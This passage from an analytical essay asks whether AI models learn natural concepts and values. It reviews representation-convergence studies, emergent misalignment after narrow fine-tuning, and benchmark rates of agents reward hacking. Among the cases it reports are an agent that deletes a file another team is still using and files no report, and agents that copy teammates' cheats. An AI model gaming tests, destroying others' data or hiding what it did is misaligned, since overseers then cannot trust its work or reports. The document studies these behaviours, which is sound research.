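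Later work has weakened the evidence for the agreement too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large networks can look alike by chance. Some measures of similarity rise with a network's width even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity to expect by chance by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures.

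They then corrected the scores of 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the count of shared neighbors. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how near. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so how to interpret the contrast is still unclear.

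Even agreement about neighbors depends on the size of the collection. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave*). In a large one, a vision model may match a picture of a car with a picture of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with another caption about the same car model. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score was still far above chance, and the score held steady when the number of neighbors grew with the collection. So the models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

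Fine distinctions matter when we attribute values. Karl's welfare and Karl's approval belong to the same broad category, and these results give us no reason to expect every model to distinguish them in the same way. Two language models might agree more closely than a language model and a vision model, since people write about approval much more than they photograph it.

But agreement between language models has other possible causes. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), networks with random weights scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained networks scored 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' common design, and training made them less alike by that measure. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of the four models tested reliably grouped concepts from the same topic,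 but only one reliably grouped expressions that mean the same thing in different words. This suggests that models agree partly because they have learned which words occur together.

If so, the experiments mostly measure similarity to human writing. To test for naturalness, we would need learners whose data and design depended much less on people. Even collections of photographs reflect what people choose to photograph, and Huh and colleagues admit that developers' wish to imitate human reasoning could cause convergence.

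*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to establish what the structures represent. Suppose the same state occurs in two networks whenever they process a picture of a dog or of a fox at dusk. The state might stand for dogs, in which case both networks are wrong about the foxes, or it might stand for dogs and foxes at dusk. Knowing that the networks share the state doesn't help us decide. Newman long ago made much the same point against Russell, and it applies here because a pattern of near and far is only structure. As with natural latents, comparing neighbors also doesn't let us distinguish a set of values from its exact reverse.

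### When narrow training has broad effects

Researchers can learn more about what a machine will pursue by training it on examples that fit two hypotheses and observing how it behaves in other situations. They have done this, partly by accident, through fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. A model fine-tuned on computer code with security holes may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

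The examples equally fit the narrow hypothesis that the model should write insecure code and the broad one that it should behave badly in general, just as green emeralds don't favor green over grue. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing requests in a single area, such as cybersecurity, can also lead to broad misbehavior.

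A simplicity prior could explain this. If a model already has a concept of bad behavior, "behave badly" is a short instruction, while "write insecure code but behave well otherwise" needs an exception. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears in many families and sizes of model, even when fine-tuning adds only a single rank-1 adapter, which is a very small adjustment to the weights. So the broad change can be small, but the narrow change might be just as small, and we would have to measure both to know which is simpler. We could find out which is more stable by testing how much further training it takes to undo each.

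Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution instead, seeking a training run that fit the examples at least as well as usual but left the model better behaved on other questions. According to the conference abstract, they tried 29 ways of varying the size of the learning steps over time and found no strong run of this kind. This is some evidence that training reaches the broad solution more easily. But the trials covered only one model and one domain, and a solution's fit to the training examples doesn't measure how simple or stable it is.

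Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. What a model has already learned therefore seems to affect how far the misbehavior spreads. The confusion that Cho and colleagues found doesn't show that it spreads because models fail to distinguish properly between bad code and bad conduct. In their experiments, morality affected judgments of grammar and not the other way round, whereas here bad code would have to affect conduct.

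Other experiments cast doubt on how stable the broad solution is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on a difference in response length. After correcting for length, the experimenters could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. If training strongly favored the broad solution, we might expect it to be harder to reverse with further training.

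The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the same answers can get substantially different misalignment scores when the judge or the threshold changes. Fine-tuning may also have made a model less capable in general, which can look like misalignment. To separate these possibilities, the benchmark covers eight kinds of misbehavior and pairs each kind of harmful training with similar but harmless training. It is not yet known why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. For now, these experiments are evidence about what is easy to learn for models already trained on a great deal of human writing, and they don't establish that the concept such models fall back on is especially natural.

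### What cheating rates leave open

An agent may pass the test for a task without doing what the test was meant to check. This is called reward hacking, and it resembles what the machine does when it hides a broken vase because it has learned to seek Karl's approval. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents do this, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

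Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't file a report.

We can't tell from these rates which concept an agent learned. An agent that never cheats may want what the user wants, but it may instead want to follow rules, avoid getting caught or pass what it recognizes as a test. Any of these motives could lead to the same behavior in the scenarios. We can infer a little more from a high rate, because an agent that often cheats is not reliably pursuing the intended goal. But we still don't know what it is pursuing instead, or whether it has the right goal and a poor idea of how to reach it.

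Better detection would not solve this problem. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. The benchmark therefore plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect whenever an agent uses one. This makes the count more accurate, but an agent may still leave a loophole alone for any of several reasons.

Cheating also depends heavily on circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. When these agents were given a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent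 of agents who had seen only an empty record before. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

Some of these experiments come closer to showing what agents want, because Vaid changed only one thing at a time. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat, so imitation probably plays a part too. An experiment on welfare and approval could likewise keep fixed what Karl will approve of, change what is good for him, and see whether the machine's choices change.
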